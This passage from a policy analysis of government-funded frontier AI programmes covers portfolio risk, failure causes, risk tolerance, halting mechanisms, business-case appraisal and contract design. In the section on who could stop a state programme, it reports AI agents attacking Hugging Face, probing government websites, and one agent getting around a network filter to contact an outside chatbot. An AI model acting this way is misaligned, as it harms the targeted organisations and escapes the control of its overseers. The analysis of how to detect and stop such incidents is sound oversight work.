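| Half dependent on each of two separate conditions | 56% | 69% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the chance that a real AI project will succeed. But the pattern matters because AI projects have so many dependencies in common. Ten teams might use ten different methods and still wait for chips from the same factory in Taiwan. They might train on one government dataset with the same errors, or adapt one company's model and inherit its weaknesses. If that company withdrew the model, all ten would stop, and a delayed budget could also stop them all.

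The need to reduce shared risks helps justify South Korea's independence rule, which stops every team from building on the same foreign model, though the teams still rely on American chips. The Manhattan Project's parallel routes and Warp Speed's three types of vaccine also reduced shared risks. A government that can't afford a second source of chips could at least pay for a second base model, or keep some projects small enough to run on older hardware.

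Stage gates can also lower the odds of success. If reviewers wrongly stop one in five of the projects that would have succeeded, the chance that at least one of the ten independent projects succeeds drops from 65% to 57%. That reduction may be worth accepting if the gates save enough money to start several more projects.

### A failed experiment or a badly run project

Failure tolerance can become an excuse for incompetence. In a 2024 study for RAND, a research organisation that advises the American government, James Ryseff and colleagues interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers about why AI projects fail. They found five main causes:

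1. Leaders misunderstand the problem they want AI to solve, or describe it badly to the technical team.
2. The organisation lacks the data to train a useful model.
3. The team cares more about using the latest technology than about solving a real problem for its users.
4. The organisation lacks the infrastructure to manage its data and put a finished model to use.
5. The problem is too hard for current AI.

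A moonshot should expect only the fifth kind of failure. Competent managers can usually detect the other four before spending much money. If an intelligence agency spends two years on a translation model and then discovers that its recordings are too poor to use, the project has failed because nobody checked the recordings first, not because the science was risky.

RAND's study mostly covers ordinary projects inside companies, so it doesn't show how often frontier research fails. It cites estimates that more than 80% of AI projects fail, but a government shouldn't use that figure in a portfolio calculation, because much of the failure results from avoidable mistakes. The study's advice to commit a team to one problem for at least a year is useful but hard to reconcile with reviews every six months. A programme could review a team's progress every six months but keep it on the same problem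 for at least a year.

A reviewer could tell the two kinds of failure apart by asking whether the team stated its main uncertainty at the start, tested it early, reported bad results promptly and left behind something others could use. A team that did all this should be able to apply again after failing, but hiding results should disqualify a team from applying again even if its model worked.

Solyndra was a failed bet that was also badly run. Its managers couldn't control the price of silicon, but the Energy Department's inspector general concluded in 2015 that the company had given the department misleading information and that the department's own checks had been inadequate. Some defenders were therefore wrong to treat the default as ordinary bad luck, though it also didn't prove, as some critics claimed, that government should never back risky technology.

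### How much danger is acceptable

Adding independent projects raises the chance of a serious accident as well as the chance that at least one project succeeds. If ten independent projects each have a 1% chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident is almost 10%.

ARIA sets separate limits for failure and danger. It accepts high risk in its research results and strategy, but only low risk in health and safety, security, legal compliance and the environment.

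The Pentagon has been less careful to separate them. In its AI strategy of January 2026, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, it states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That is a choice about safety risk, but without a limit, a programme manager could use it to justify almost anything.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked American national security specialists where the limit should be. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran the survey with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The researchers sent 350 invitations through professional networks and respondents' suggestions, and 111 people completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government.

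Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. They also said how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. The best-known result is that 61% gave an estimate at or above the risk they said society should accept.

That figure comes from the 56 people who gave definite answers to both questions, so it represents about 34 of the 111 respondents. Respondents answered in ranges, such as 1% to 5%. Of the 56, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit and 39% put it in a lower one. The remaining 16% chose the same range for both, so their estimate could have been slightly above or below their limit. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's press release for the survey, overstates the result by reporting it as the view of "a majority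 of national security experts". People who worry about AI may also have been more likely to accept the survey invitation.

The survey closed before the hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents became public, and Tkeshelashvili expects that the news would have influenced the answers. Many experienced officials already thought their country was taking a larger risk than it should. But their answers vary too widely to give a programme a limit it could adopt. About a third of those who answered would accept less than a 1% chance of catastrophe, while 12% would accept 20% or more.

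Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that neither AI companies nor safety researchers should set this limit. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the study of technological risk. He thought experts in a democracy should measure a risk and let society's representatives decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested a ceiling of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

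Average death rates like Starr's don't work well for rare catastrophes. A 1% chance of an accident that kills 10 million people by 2050 comes to about 4,000 expected deaths a year, or roughly 0.5 per million people worldwide. That is far below Starr's ceiling, yet about a third of the survey's respondents wouldn't accept that chance. Khlaaf and West note that safety engineers therefore have a separate measure for events that kill many people at once. An AI programme would need one too.

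### Who could stop a state programme

Companies themselves decided to stop work for safety reasons in 2026. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. It also delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in another run got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites.

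OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had better safeguards. It also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after announcing the wider pause. This shows that a leading laboratory can pause and remain at the frontier. But no outside body had to agree to OpenAI's decisions about when to stop, which safeguards were sufficient and when to start again. OpenAI has since let some outside evaluators work inside the company, as thezvi notes.

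A government has even less experience of stopping its own programme. Survey respondents told Tkeshelashvili and colleagues that no institution had a procedure for acting on a warning that AI was escaping human control. The White House informally asked Anthropic to limit access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, but it had no specific legal power to block the model and no published threshold, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. An informal request would be even weaker inside a federal laboratory, because the officials asking for a pause might answer to the president who had ordered the laboratory to race.

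Congress could refuse funding, but budgets take months and a training run can become dangerous in days. A court might also be able to stop a programme. ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) recounts that Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT. He could point to incidents that had become public, whereas a state official might never hear about a similar incident in a classified programme.

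The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would let the government suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. For a state programme, Congress would have to give that power to a body outside the programme, as the Food and Drug Administration was outside Warp Speed. Otherwise the government would be deciding whether to suspend itself. ARIA's approach would not be enough, because the outside committee for its solar geoengineering programme can see all the project information and publish its concerns at any time, but can't stop the work. Gur defended this because committees tend to choose cautiously. That is a good argument if the programme risks only a wasted grant, but a poor one if it could harm people outside the programme. In a classified programme, the committee also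 might not be free to publish anything.

The criteria for stopping would have to be specific enough to apply during a crisis. For example, training could stop automatically if an agent reached any system outside its test network, as OpenAI's did on 20 September. It could restart only after outside testers had repeated the conditions and failed to reproduce the escape. This rule would sometimes stop a harmless run, so the programme's budget and schedule should allow for several such stops. Otherwise, every false alarm will give managers another reason to weaken the rule.

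## The business case: cost, benefit and what firms would do anyway

A programme that allows for failed projects and false alarms costs more than one that assumes everything will go well, so its sponsors must show that it is still worth the money. In Britain they do this in a business case, a written argument that a public programme is needed, worth its cost, affordable and deliverable. Officials must write one for any significant spending. HM Treasury's *Guidance on Developing Business Cases* (2026) divides the case into five parts, which the right-hand column below applies to a government frontier model.

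| Part | What officials must show | A question for a government frontier model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strategic | Government has a good reason to act | What would go wrong if private firms carried on alone? |
| Economic | The chosen option is the best value for money | Could the state get the same security for less? |
| Commercial | Suppliers can deliver on workable terms | Who bears the loss if the chips arrive late? |
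| Financial | The public bodies involved can afford it | Who pays for the next model, and the one after that? |
| Management | The people in charge can deliver it | Who decides when to stop a training run? |

The US-China Commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project-like programme covers some of the commercial part of a business case and little else. A recommendation to Congress doesn't have to be a business case, but somebody would have to write the rest before a finance ministry could judge the proposal.

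*The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising spending proposals, tells officials to compare about five options in the economic part of a business case, rather than consider only a favoured plan. One must be "business as usual", meaning what happens if the programme doesn't go ahead, and another should be the minimum that would meet the objectives.

For frontier AI, the business-as-usual option would be private development under the voluntary White House accord. The minimum option might be to pay for better security at the private laboratories, which Harris and Harris recommend with or without a national project. The other options could be a mission programme, a government computing cluster and a full central project. Advocates of a central project mostly argue that it would be better than business as usual, but a Treasury official would also ask whether it is better than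 paying for better security alone.

Under business as usual, companies will go on training models and agencies will go on buying them, so much of the benefit expected from a government programme may arise without it. Officials call that part of the benefit deadweight. The rest, which would not have arisen without public money, is additionality. Anyone who underestimates what would happen under business as usual will overstate the additionality and make the programme look better than it is.

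Officials also have to explain why companies can't do the job themselves. They usually cite a market failure, such as lenders being unable to tell which borrowers are sound. That is hard to argue for general AI models, whose makers have raised enormous sums. National security is a better argument, because a company can't charge each citizen for protection from attack and so will provide too little of it. The Green Book lists national security as a standard example of this problem. The argument supports public money for guarding model weights or for models that work with classified data, but it is much weaker for a general model that already has millions of paying customers.

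### Why security is hard to price

Officials should put a money value on benefits where they can. This is usually possible for higher wages or lower carbon emissions, but the Green Book describes effects on national security as generally "unmonetisable".

Suppose an AI system gives a government two extra weeks' warning of an invasion. To put a monetary value on that warning, officials would have to estimate how likely the invasion was, how often the system would spot it before human analysts did, whether ministers would act on the warning, and how much damage their action would prevent. Invasions are rare, so officials would have few past cases to base these estimates on. And if the troops go home after a warning, nobody can be sure that they would otherwise have attacked.

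Officials can get around this by calculating how large the unpriced benefit would have to be for the programme to break even, then saying whether that is plausible. The Treasury calls the break-even figure a switching value. If a warning system costs $460 million a year and the crisis it is meant to prevent would cost $100 billion, the system breaks even if it cuts the annual chance of that crisis by 0.46 percentage points.

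The answer depends heavily on the crisis assumed. If the damage would be $1 trillion, a cut of 0.046 points is enough, and no test could distinguish a system that achieves this from one that has no effect. Almost any security programme passes if its sponsors assume a bad enough war. A switching value is therefore better for ruling out a programme that needs an implausibly large benefit than for proving that one is worthwhile.

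Another method is to fix the objective and look for the cheapest way to reach it. Officials could compare the cost of each extra day's warning from AI, from more satellites and from more human analysts. They would still not know what an extra day was worth, but they could avoid paying more than necessary for it.

The UK Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* rejects fixed pass marks for the benefit-cost ratio, which is the priced benefits divided by the priced costs. A programme with a ratio below one can still go ahead if its unpriced benefits are large enough. That is sensible for defence, but it also lets sponsors cite "security" to justify any gap between a programme's costs and the benefits it can demonstrate. According to the Treasury's *Publishing business cases*, since June 2025 departments have had to publish a business case for each major project within four months of Treasury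 approval. Publication offers some protection against this misuse, but a classified AI programme would presumably have to keep the most important parts of its business case secret.

### A real proposal: AI for strategic warning

Strategic warning means telling leaders about a possible war, coup or collapse early enough for them to act. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, propose an AI moonshot for this purpose, to be run jointly by American and British intelligence agencies. Their report comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project and the Alan Turing Institute's security centre.

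In April 2025 they found no AI system that could reliably predict where a crisis would break out, and some of the specialists they interviewed doubted that one ever would. Prediction is hard because conflicts are rare, the records are patchy, and one person's impulsive decision can start a revolution, as a Tunisian fruit seller's did in the Arab Spring. They see more promise in tracking the conditions that make conflict likely, and in working out what could follow in the hours after a shock.

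Agencies would start by agreeing on common data standards and collecting records of tens of thousands of past conflicts and crises. Most existing collections hold a few hundred at best. Agencies would also add less obvious material, such as data on economic grievances, leaders' beliefs and dating-app activity that reveals troop movements.

A set of separate models would come next. Companies might build some to analyse public sources across a whole region, while agencies built smaller ones for secret material about particular groups or individuals. Analysts would compare the results instead of relying on any one model. After that, and only with large advances in both AI and the theory of conflict, a contractor would combine everything into one simulation and run it thousands of times to see how wars might start.

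Balakrishnan and colleagues estimate the cost of each phase by comparing it with a type of military organisation. They take the figures from a 2019 Congressional Budget Office study of the cost of staff and facilities for new American space commands.

| Phase | Staff | Start-up cost | Cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Data | 40–300 | Under $10 million | $10–60 million |
| 2. Separate models | 1,200–1,300 | $220–560 million | $240–460 million |
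| 3. One simulation | 400–600 | $520–1,060 million | $80–120 million |

They don't add these up or say how long each phase would last. If each took three years, the total would be roughly $1.7 billion to $3.6 billion. They warn that the bill could be larger if the workforce grew to the size of a military department, with 5,400 to 7,400 people. Start-up costs could then reach $3.2 billion, followed by up to $1.5 billion a year.

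The table leaves out what could be the biggest cost, training AI models, because a space command doesn't train any. Elsewhere in the chapter, Balakrishnan and colleagues cite industry forecasts that a frontier model would cost $10 billion by 2026 and that computing clusters would cost $100 billion in 2027. They add that even this might not be enough for the final simulation. Ten billion dollars is more than nine times the highest start-up cost they give for that phase. They expect private companies to do much of the development, so the government could use the results without paying for all of it. Whether the programme costs $3 billion or $100 billion therefore depends mostly on how much of the development firms would do anyway.

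They also discuss costs without putting figures on them. Working alone would duplicate allies' work, but sharing it would require reconciling different laws and deciding who may see which data. Relying on one supplier would weaken the government's control and could raise prices later. They write most about the cost of not acting, which includes lost lives, surprise attacks and the possibility that China builds such a system first. Avoiding these harms is really the programme's benefit, and they put no money value on it. They give a rough price for the staff but don't estimate how much earlier a warning would come or what that would be worth.

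Balakrishnan and colleagues originally planned to compare building a system inside government, buying one from industry and leaving the work to human analysts. They concluded that each phase might mix these approaches, and they dropped the full comparison because too much of the technology didn't exist. That was honest, but it left out human analysts, the option that matters most in a business case. Hiring another 1,200 analysts would also cost a few hundred million dollars a year, and nobody has shown that the models would give better warning.

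### Building in-house or contracting out

Security is the main reason to build such a system inside government. Staff with clearances could work on secret data under existing rules, and no supplier could withdraw the model during a crisis. But the state would have to pay all the start-up costs, and its own barriers to sharing data would slow the work. One government official told the researchers that public models were unlikely to be at the centre of the field.

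Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest dividing the work by whether it needs a security clearance. Work that doesn't need one is usually cheaper outside government, so companies can build the models that process public sources. Officials would still have to take part at the prototype stage, to keep the work classified. Balakrishnan and colleagues advise against choosing a single supplier now, because nobody knows where technical advances will come from and a supplier without rivals has little reason to keep its prices down.

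Their final phase fits badly with this advice. It ends with one integrator, or very few, running the whole simulation and knowing the system better than the agencies buying it. The agencies would need to own the data and the test results, and to keep enough technical staff to move both to a competitor. Otherwise they would end up dependent on one company after avoiding that in the first two phases.

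Another advantage of this order is that the cheap phase comes first. Three years of data collection would cost less than $200 million, and agencies could use the data for other analysis even if they never built the simulation. The researchers also suggest testing the models on past crises, by checking whether one could have predicted Pearl Harbor or the attacks of 11 September 2001 from the information available beforehand. This test needs care with modern language models, because their training data includes thousands of accounts of both attacks and they may seem to predict what they have memorised. Crises that began after a model's training ended would be a fairer test, though there are fewer of them.

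### Public sums beside private ones

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At almost $2 billion a day, they would match the Genesis Mission's $5 billion in about two and a half days and Britain's £620 million package in less than half a day. A programme that took the same share of today's economy as the Manhattan Project did at its peak would cost about $120 billion a year, or about a sixth of what the four companies planned to spend.

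The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. Capital spending also covers warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and firms will use much of the AI equipment to answer customers' questions rather than to train new models. But the comparison still undermines one argument for a central project, that only a government could pay for computing on the necessary scale.

That argument looked better in July 2025, when *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimated that an American national project could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 computing operations by the end of 2027. That would be about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's training run and 500 times the largest run Berg and Ho knew of, and would come roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. They work at or with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI.

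Berg and Ho reached this figure in two ways. The first starts from NASA's share of the economy at the peak of Apollo, which would be about $244 billion a year today. They assume that a project spends this amount each year for three years, with 80% going to hardware, and that each dollar buys 30% more computing every year. Running all the chips for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed would then give 1.2 × 10^29 operations. For the second, they project Nvidia's sales to American customers and assume that all the chips, equivalent to about 27 million Nvidia H100s, are pooled in one project. This gives 3 × 10^29 operations.

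Despite the title, that budget is twice what it would be if based on the Manhattan Project's peak spending. Under the same assumptions, the smaller budget would buy about 6 × 10^28 operations, half as many but still nearly 3,000 times the number used to train GPT-4.

Berg and Ho mostly test whether this is physically possible. The site would draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but they think new gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it if the government took priority. They assume political support and ample money. They concede that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chips, and that engineers need time for trial runs before they can safely attempt a run that large.

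Private spending has since overtaken the budget. The four companies planned to spend almost exactly as much in 2026 alone as the government would in three years at $244 billion a year, or $732 billion. The government's remaining advantage would be its power to combine chips now spread among competitors. Berg and Ho estimate that this alone would multiply the computing available to the largest project by four or five and bring progress forward by about a year. The budget doesn't account for the work those chips would stop doing, including work for hospitals, banks and the Pentagon.

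The timetable has also slipped. No national project has started, and three years of spending from January 2027 would last until the end of 2029. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, an earlier Epoch AI study, calculated that the large data centres companies were already discussing for 2030 could support training runs of between 10^28 and 3 × 10^29 operations. A late government project would buy better chips than Berg and Ho assumed, but companies would buy them too. The two-year lead that justified the expense could largely disappear before the project was ready.

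### A ten-billion example

Suppose a government AI programme costs $10 billion and has a 20% chance of producing benefits worth $40 billion and an 80% chance of producing nothing. Its average benefit is 20% of $40 billion, or $8 billion. That is $2 billion less than the programme costs, so the government should not fund it in this form.

Now suppose a $1 billion pilot would show whether the full programme was going to work. Four times out of five the programme would fail, so the government stops after losing $1 billion. One time in five it would work, so the government spends another $10 billion to gain $40 billion. The average result becomes a gain of $5 billion. The improvement comes entirely from not spending $10 billion on programmes that were going to fail, since the technology is no better than before.

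This calculation still attributes all the benefit to the programme. If companies would have delivered 60% of it anyway, the programme adds only $16 billion when it succeeds.

| Plan | Calculation ($ billion) | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start the full programme at once | 0.2 × 40 − 10 | −2 |
| Run the pilot first | 0.2 × (40 − 10) − 1 | +5 |
| Run the pilot first, with 60% deadweight | 0.2 × (16 − 10) − 1 | +0.2 |

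A gain of $0.2 billion is too small to rely on. It disappears if the full programme costs 10% more than planned, and the average overrun for IT projects in Flyvbjerg's records was 73%. It also disappears if companies would have delivered 62.5% of the benefit anyway instead of 60%, and nobody can estimate that share to within three percentage points.

British officials reduce the value of later benefits by 3.5% for each year of delay, so $40 billion arriving in ten years is worth about $28 billion now. At that rate, the last plan in the table loses about $0.7 billion.

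The pilot in this example is also unrealistically accurate. If it wrongly approved one in five of the programmes that were going to fail, the last plan would lose $1.4 billion on average. Pilots could be even less reliable for frontier AI, because developers often can't tell from a small model what a much larger one will be able to do. A pilot that could show this might have to be nearly as big as the programme. Pilots should work better for narrower aims. For example, an agency can cheaply test whether its recordings are good enough to train a translation model, or whether analysts with an AI tool spot a crisis sooner than analysts without one.

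The 60% figure most needs evidence, but the people who know most about it have reasons to misstate it. Companies that want a grant will claim that they couldn't do the work without one, while those that fear a government competitor will claim that they were about to do it anyway. Officials can learn more from what companies have already announced and what they have had years to build but haven't. On that basis, deadweight is probably close to 100% for a better general chatbot and low for a model trained on classified intelligence that no company is allowed to see.

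Sometimes a programme only produces a result sooner than companies would have. Suppose the $40 billion benefit comes as $4 billion a year for ten years, and companies would have produced the same thing two years after the government. The programme then adds only the first two years of benefit, worth $8 billion. If it cost $10 billion, its cost would exceed its benefit even if it were certain to succeed.

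People who think AGI will be decisive would reject that calculation, because they don't think every year is worth the same. If Aschenbrenner is right that a lead of a few months could settle a war, nearly all the value lies in the two years that the programme gains. If AI spreads more like electricity, as Chessen and Martell expect, a two-year head start on a model matters much less. A business case should state which view it assumes, because that choice affects the result far more than any refinement of the costs.

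### Assets that go out of date

Deadweight also grows with time. A government model may be the best in the world at a task when it is finished, but its advantage shrinks with every commercial release. ARIA dropped its plan for specialised AI systems in 2025 for this reason. If the $40 billion benefit in the example depended on a four-year lead and the lead lasted only one year, the benefit would fall to $10 billion and only just cover the cost.

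The equipment also ages quickly. Berg and Ho write off chips over four years in their estimate of existing American computing power. They assume that each dollar buys 30% more computing every year, so a dollar spent four years later buys almost three times as much. A government that waits therefore gets more computing for its money but starts using it later.

British appraisals normally cover 60 years for new buildings and ten years for most other proposals. A data centre's walls and power supply might last for decades, but its chips would not last ten years. If $10 billion of chips needed replacing every four years, a ten-year programme would have to spend that sum three times, for a total of $30 billion. The Green Book requires officials to include the upkeep needed to sustain the benefits. If they promise that a programme will stay at the frontier, they must include the cost of every later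 model, so a one-off sum for "building AGI" is misleading.

Some of what a programme pays for holds its value much better than models and chips do. Well-organised intelligence data can train next year's model as well as this year's, and a guarded site with a good power supply can house several generations of chips. Staff who know how to test a model will still be useful when a different company makes the best one. Where companies offer models and chips on acceptable terms, the government would usually do better to rent them and keep the data, sites and staff in-house. The case for owning a model is strongest where a supplier's refusal would be dangerous. In that situation, an older model the government owns may be worth more than a newer one the supplier could withdraw.

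### Taking a share in the companies

If public money helps to make AI companies rich, taxpayers might reasonably want something back. One way to get it is for the government to take shares in the companies it funds. Shares in Tesla would have let taxpayers gain from the company's success as well as from the interest on its government loan.

The idea became prominent in June 2026, in a form that didn't depend on public funding. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. The bill would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, equal to half the equity of every firm with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue, according to Aruba Today's *Bernie Sanders pushes 50-percent public stake in AI giants*. A public fund would hold the shares, which Sanders valued at $7 trillion, and pay out 5% a year, or $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 for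 each American.

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund, according to a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. The AP reports that the public would also get direct influence over the companies' decisions. Firms with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI work so that the public received half of the AI business (Quartz, 2026).

The Next Web (2026) described the bill as going further than anything from Silicon Valley or the White House. President Trump had said on 5 June that a government stake could be "a partnership with the American public", but his officials disagreed about what to do with one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the money into Trump Accounts, a federal savings scheme for children, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI reportedly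 offered a 5% stake, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026). The offer was worth more than eight times the announced funding for the Genesis Mission, though in shares, not cash.

Thierer rejected such stakes as "soft" nationalisation. Mike Masnick of Techdirt criticised Trump's version, suspecting that companies were offering shares to escape political pressure. He also asked how the money would reach the public and who would suffer if inflated AI valuations fell. Sanders says that under his own bill the companies, not the government, would bear such losses.

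He is right that the Treasury would lose no cash, since it would have paid nothing for the shares. But a fund that owned half of the companies would bear half of any fall in their value. If the companies lost half their value, the payment would drop to about $500 a person, and people who had come to depend on the money would call that a loss. The fund might also struggle to pay 5% in good years. Companies that are still spending heavily on data centres may pay little or no dividend, so the fund might have to sell shares, gradually reducing its stake.

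In a business case, a stake of this kind is a transfer from shareholders to the public, so it can't justify a wasteful programme. It can make a worthwhile programme fairer, and it can reduce the net cost to the taxpayer, though usually by less than people expect. In the $10 billion example, suppose half of the $40 billion benefit becomes profit for the participating companies. The government spends $3 billion on average, because it always pays for the pilot and has a one-in-five chance of paying for the full programme. A 50% share of those profits would return $2 billion on average, and a 5% share would return only $0.2 billion.

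Sanders's fund would collect far more because it would own half of the companies' entire business, including products that no public programme paid for. If investors expected the government to take half of the next successful industry too, they would put less money into it, and the state might have to fund work that companies would otherwise have funded themselves.

The bill had no official cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, and by September he was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence instead. Public ownership would have been hard to combine with a ban. Sanders wanted public ownership partly so that Americans could slow AI down, but a long pause would probably have cut the value of the fund and the yearly payment to every voter. A government that owned half the industry would also have a financial reason to keep a profitable model running when its own safety testers wanted to switch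 it off.

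## What would bring private firms in

Governments can't easily buy the help of leading AI companies, because those companies earn so much from other customers. Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. That is about $90 million a day. Its prototype contract with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, or a little over two days' revenue.

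The company doesn't lack capital either. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in October, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Its share sale in November brought in another $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. It reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half year, but The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge, which grew because investors valued the company more highly. The operating loss was $693 million.

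Older defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin, which makes nearly three-quarters of its sales to the American government, can't easily refuse the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic is in a stronger position because no customer provides more than 10% of its revenue. A moonshot that offered such a company a few hundred million dollars would compete for its researchers' time with customers who pay more and require less paperwork.

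### What a government can offer besides money

In *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025), Ben Buchanan and Tantum Collins, who both worked on AI in the Biden White House, propose an exchange between the government and AI companies. They accept that private capital now pays for AI on a scale that once required a government, but argue that companies still need electricity, foreign talent and protection from spies, which only the state can provide or make easier to get. The government would help meet these needs, and in return companies would help the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI.

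Electricity is probably the strongest part of the government's offer. Buchanan and Collins cite an estimate by Anthropic, which Buchanan advises, that American AI will need 50 gigawatts of new power by 2028, about as much as Argentina uses. A company can pay for a power station, but it needs government approval to build one and to run transmission lines across several states.

IFP developed this into a more detailed proposal in its 2025 advice to the White House. The government would create "Special Compute Zones" for AI sites of at least five gigawatts, on federal land, beside existing nuclear plants or at retired coal plants. It would speed up permits, help to finance new kinds of power station and put the sites' orders for turbines and transformers ahead of other customers'. Companies that built there would have to protect their models against the best state-backed hackers.

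The exchange would also give companies a commercial reason to invest in security. If laboratories needed good security to get electricity two years sooner, the more secure ones would have an advantage over their rivals. However, companies are already building huge data centres without such zones, so they would accept the conditions only if the government could deliver power faster. Three years of litigation over a zone would remove that benefit.

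Direct help with security would cost the government less. Buchanan and Collins suggest sharing intelligence about hacking attempts, helping to vet foreign recruits and advising on security procedures. Companies might want this help even if they had no interest in a moonshot, because the theft of a model would hurt their business as well as national security.

Government can also offer companies expertise based on classified knowledge, which they can't buy. Government scientists have information about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons that most AI researchers may not legally see, so they can test whether a model would help someone build one. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*. Developers often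 gave CAISI versions with reduced safeguards. The testing warns developers of problems before release and gives the government an early view of new models. The Genesis Mission similarly offers its industrial partners access to scientific data.

Legal protection needs more care. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends antitrust guidance on when competing companies may share safety information. It also recommends that Congress settle in advance who is liable when AI causes harm, which is different from excusing companies from liability. American law shielded makers of COVID-19 vaccines from most lawsuits, but regulators checked the vaccines before anyone sold them. An AI company with the same shield and no regulator would have less reason to be careful.

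The government can also promise to buy what companies develop. CNAS expects government and business buyers to be more cautious than consumers, so their orders could reward companies for safer products. A promise to buy matters most for products with few other customers, such as a tool that detects a hidden backdoor in someone else's model. IFP suggests commitments to buy better interpretability methods, which are ways of working out what happens inside a model and why it gives the answers it does.

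### Four ways to divide the risk

Once a company is interested, the contract determines who loses money if the work goes badly.

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government pays the contractor's allowable costs as they arise, plus a fee. On American research contracts, a fixed fee is normally limited to 15% of the estimated cost. The contractor risks very little, which makes sense when nobody can reliably estimate the cost of the work. But the contractor also has little reason to finish early or spend less, and it must keep accounts that meet government auditors' requirements. A software company that has never worked for the government may have to set up a separate accounting system before it can start.

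A milestone payment is a fixed sum for an agreed result, whatever the work costs. If a test that should have cost $20 million costs $50 million, the company pays the difference. The government can still lose the payments it made for early milestones if the company fails at a later one. Officials also have to choose milestones that show real progress, since a contractor will concentrate on whatever triggers payment.

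An advance purchase commitment, such as Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine contract, leaves the company with nearly all the risk of failure. The company also has to trust that a future government will keep the promise.

"Other transactions" are US government agreements that most federal procurement rules don't cover. The name comes from the 1958 law that created NASA and let it enter into contracts, leases, cooperative agreements and "other transactions". Officials and companies can negotiate who owns the inventions, what records the company keeps and how payment works. The government can reimburse costs or pay by milestone, so who bears the risk depends on the terms of each agreement.

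| Arrangement | When the government pays | Who pays for an overrun | Who loses if the work fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost reimbursement | As the contractor spends | Mostly the government | The government |
| Milestone payments | At each agreed result | The firm | Both, depending on when it fails |
| Advance purchase commitment | On delivery | The firm | The firm |
| Other transaction | As negotiated | As negotiated | As negotiated |

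The Pentagon can fund prototypes through agreements called other transactions. A company that isn't a traditional defence contractor can usually join without sharing the cost, while a group of traditional contractors normally has to pay at least a third. If the prototype works and the original award was competitive, the Pentagon can order production without holding another competition. For a start-up, the chance of that larger order may be worth more than the prototype money. But this also means a company can win a small experimental agreement and then receive a very large contract that nobody else had a chance to bid for.

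### A worked example

Suppose a project costs a company $400 million and has a 30% chance of success. If it succeeds, the company can sell the product to other customers for $500 million. Its expected revenue is 30% of $500 million, or $150 million, so without public money the company would expect to lose $250 million and wouldn't start.

The government could promise a payment, P, only on success. The company breaks even on average when (figures in $ million):

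0.3 × (500 + P) = 400

This gives a payment of about $833 million. The government could instead pay $125 million for certain and a smaller sum on success:

125 + 0.3 × (500 + P) = 400

The success payment then falls to about $417 million. The government's expected cost is $250 million under both the first offer (30% of $833 million) and the second ($125 million plus 30% of $417 million). But the company could lose $400 million under the first offer and only $275 million under the second.

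| Government's offer ($ million) | Firm's result if the project fails | Firm's result if it succeeds | Government's expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 833 on success | −400 | +933 | 250 |
| 125 for certain, 417 on success | −275 | +642 | 250 |
| 250 for certain | −150 | +350 | 250 |
| All 400 reimbursed | 0 | +500 | 400 |

The three offers with the same expected cost will attract different companies. A start-up with $300 million in the bank couldn't survive a $400 million loss, even if that loss were unlikely, but it might accept the offer with $125 million in advance. A company with $131 billion in cash would lose about 0.3% of it.

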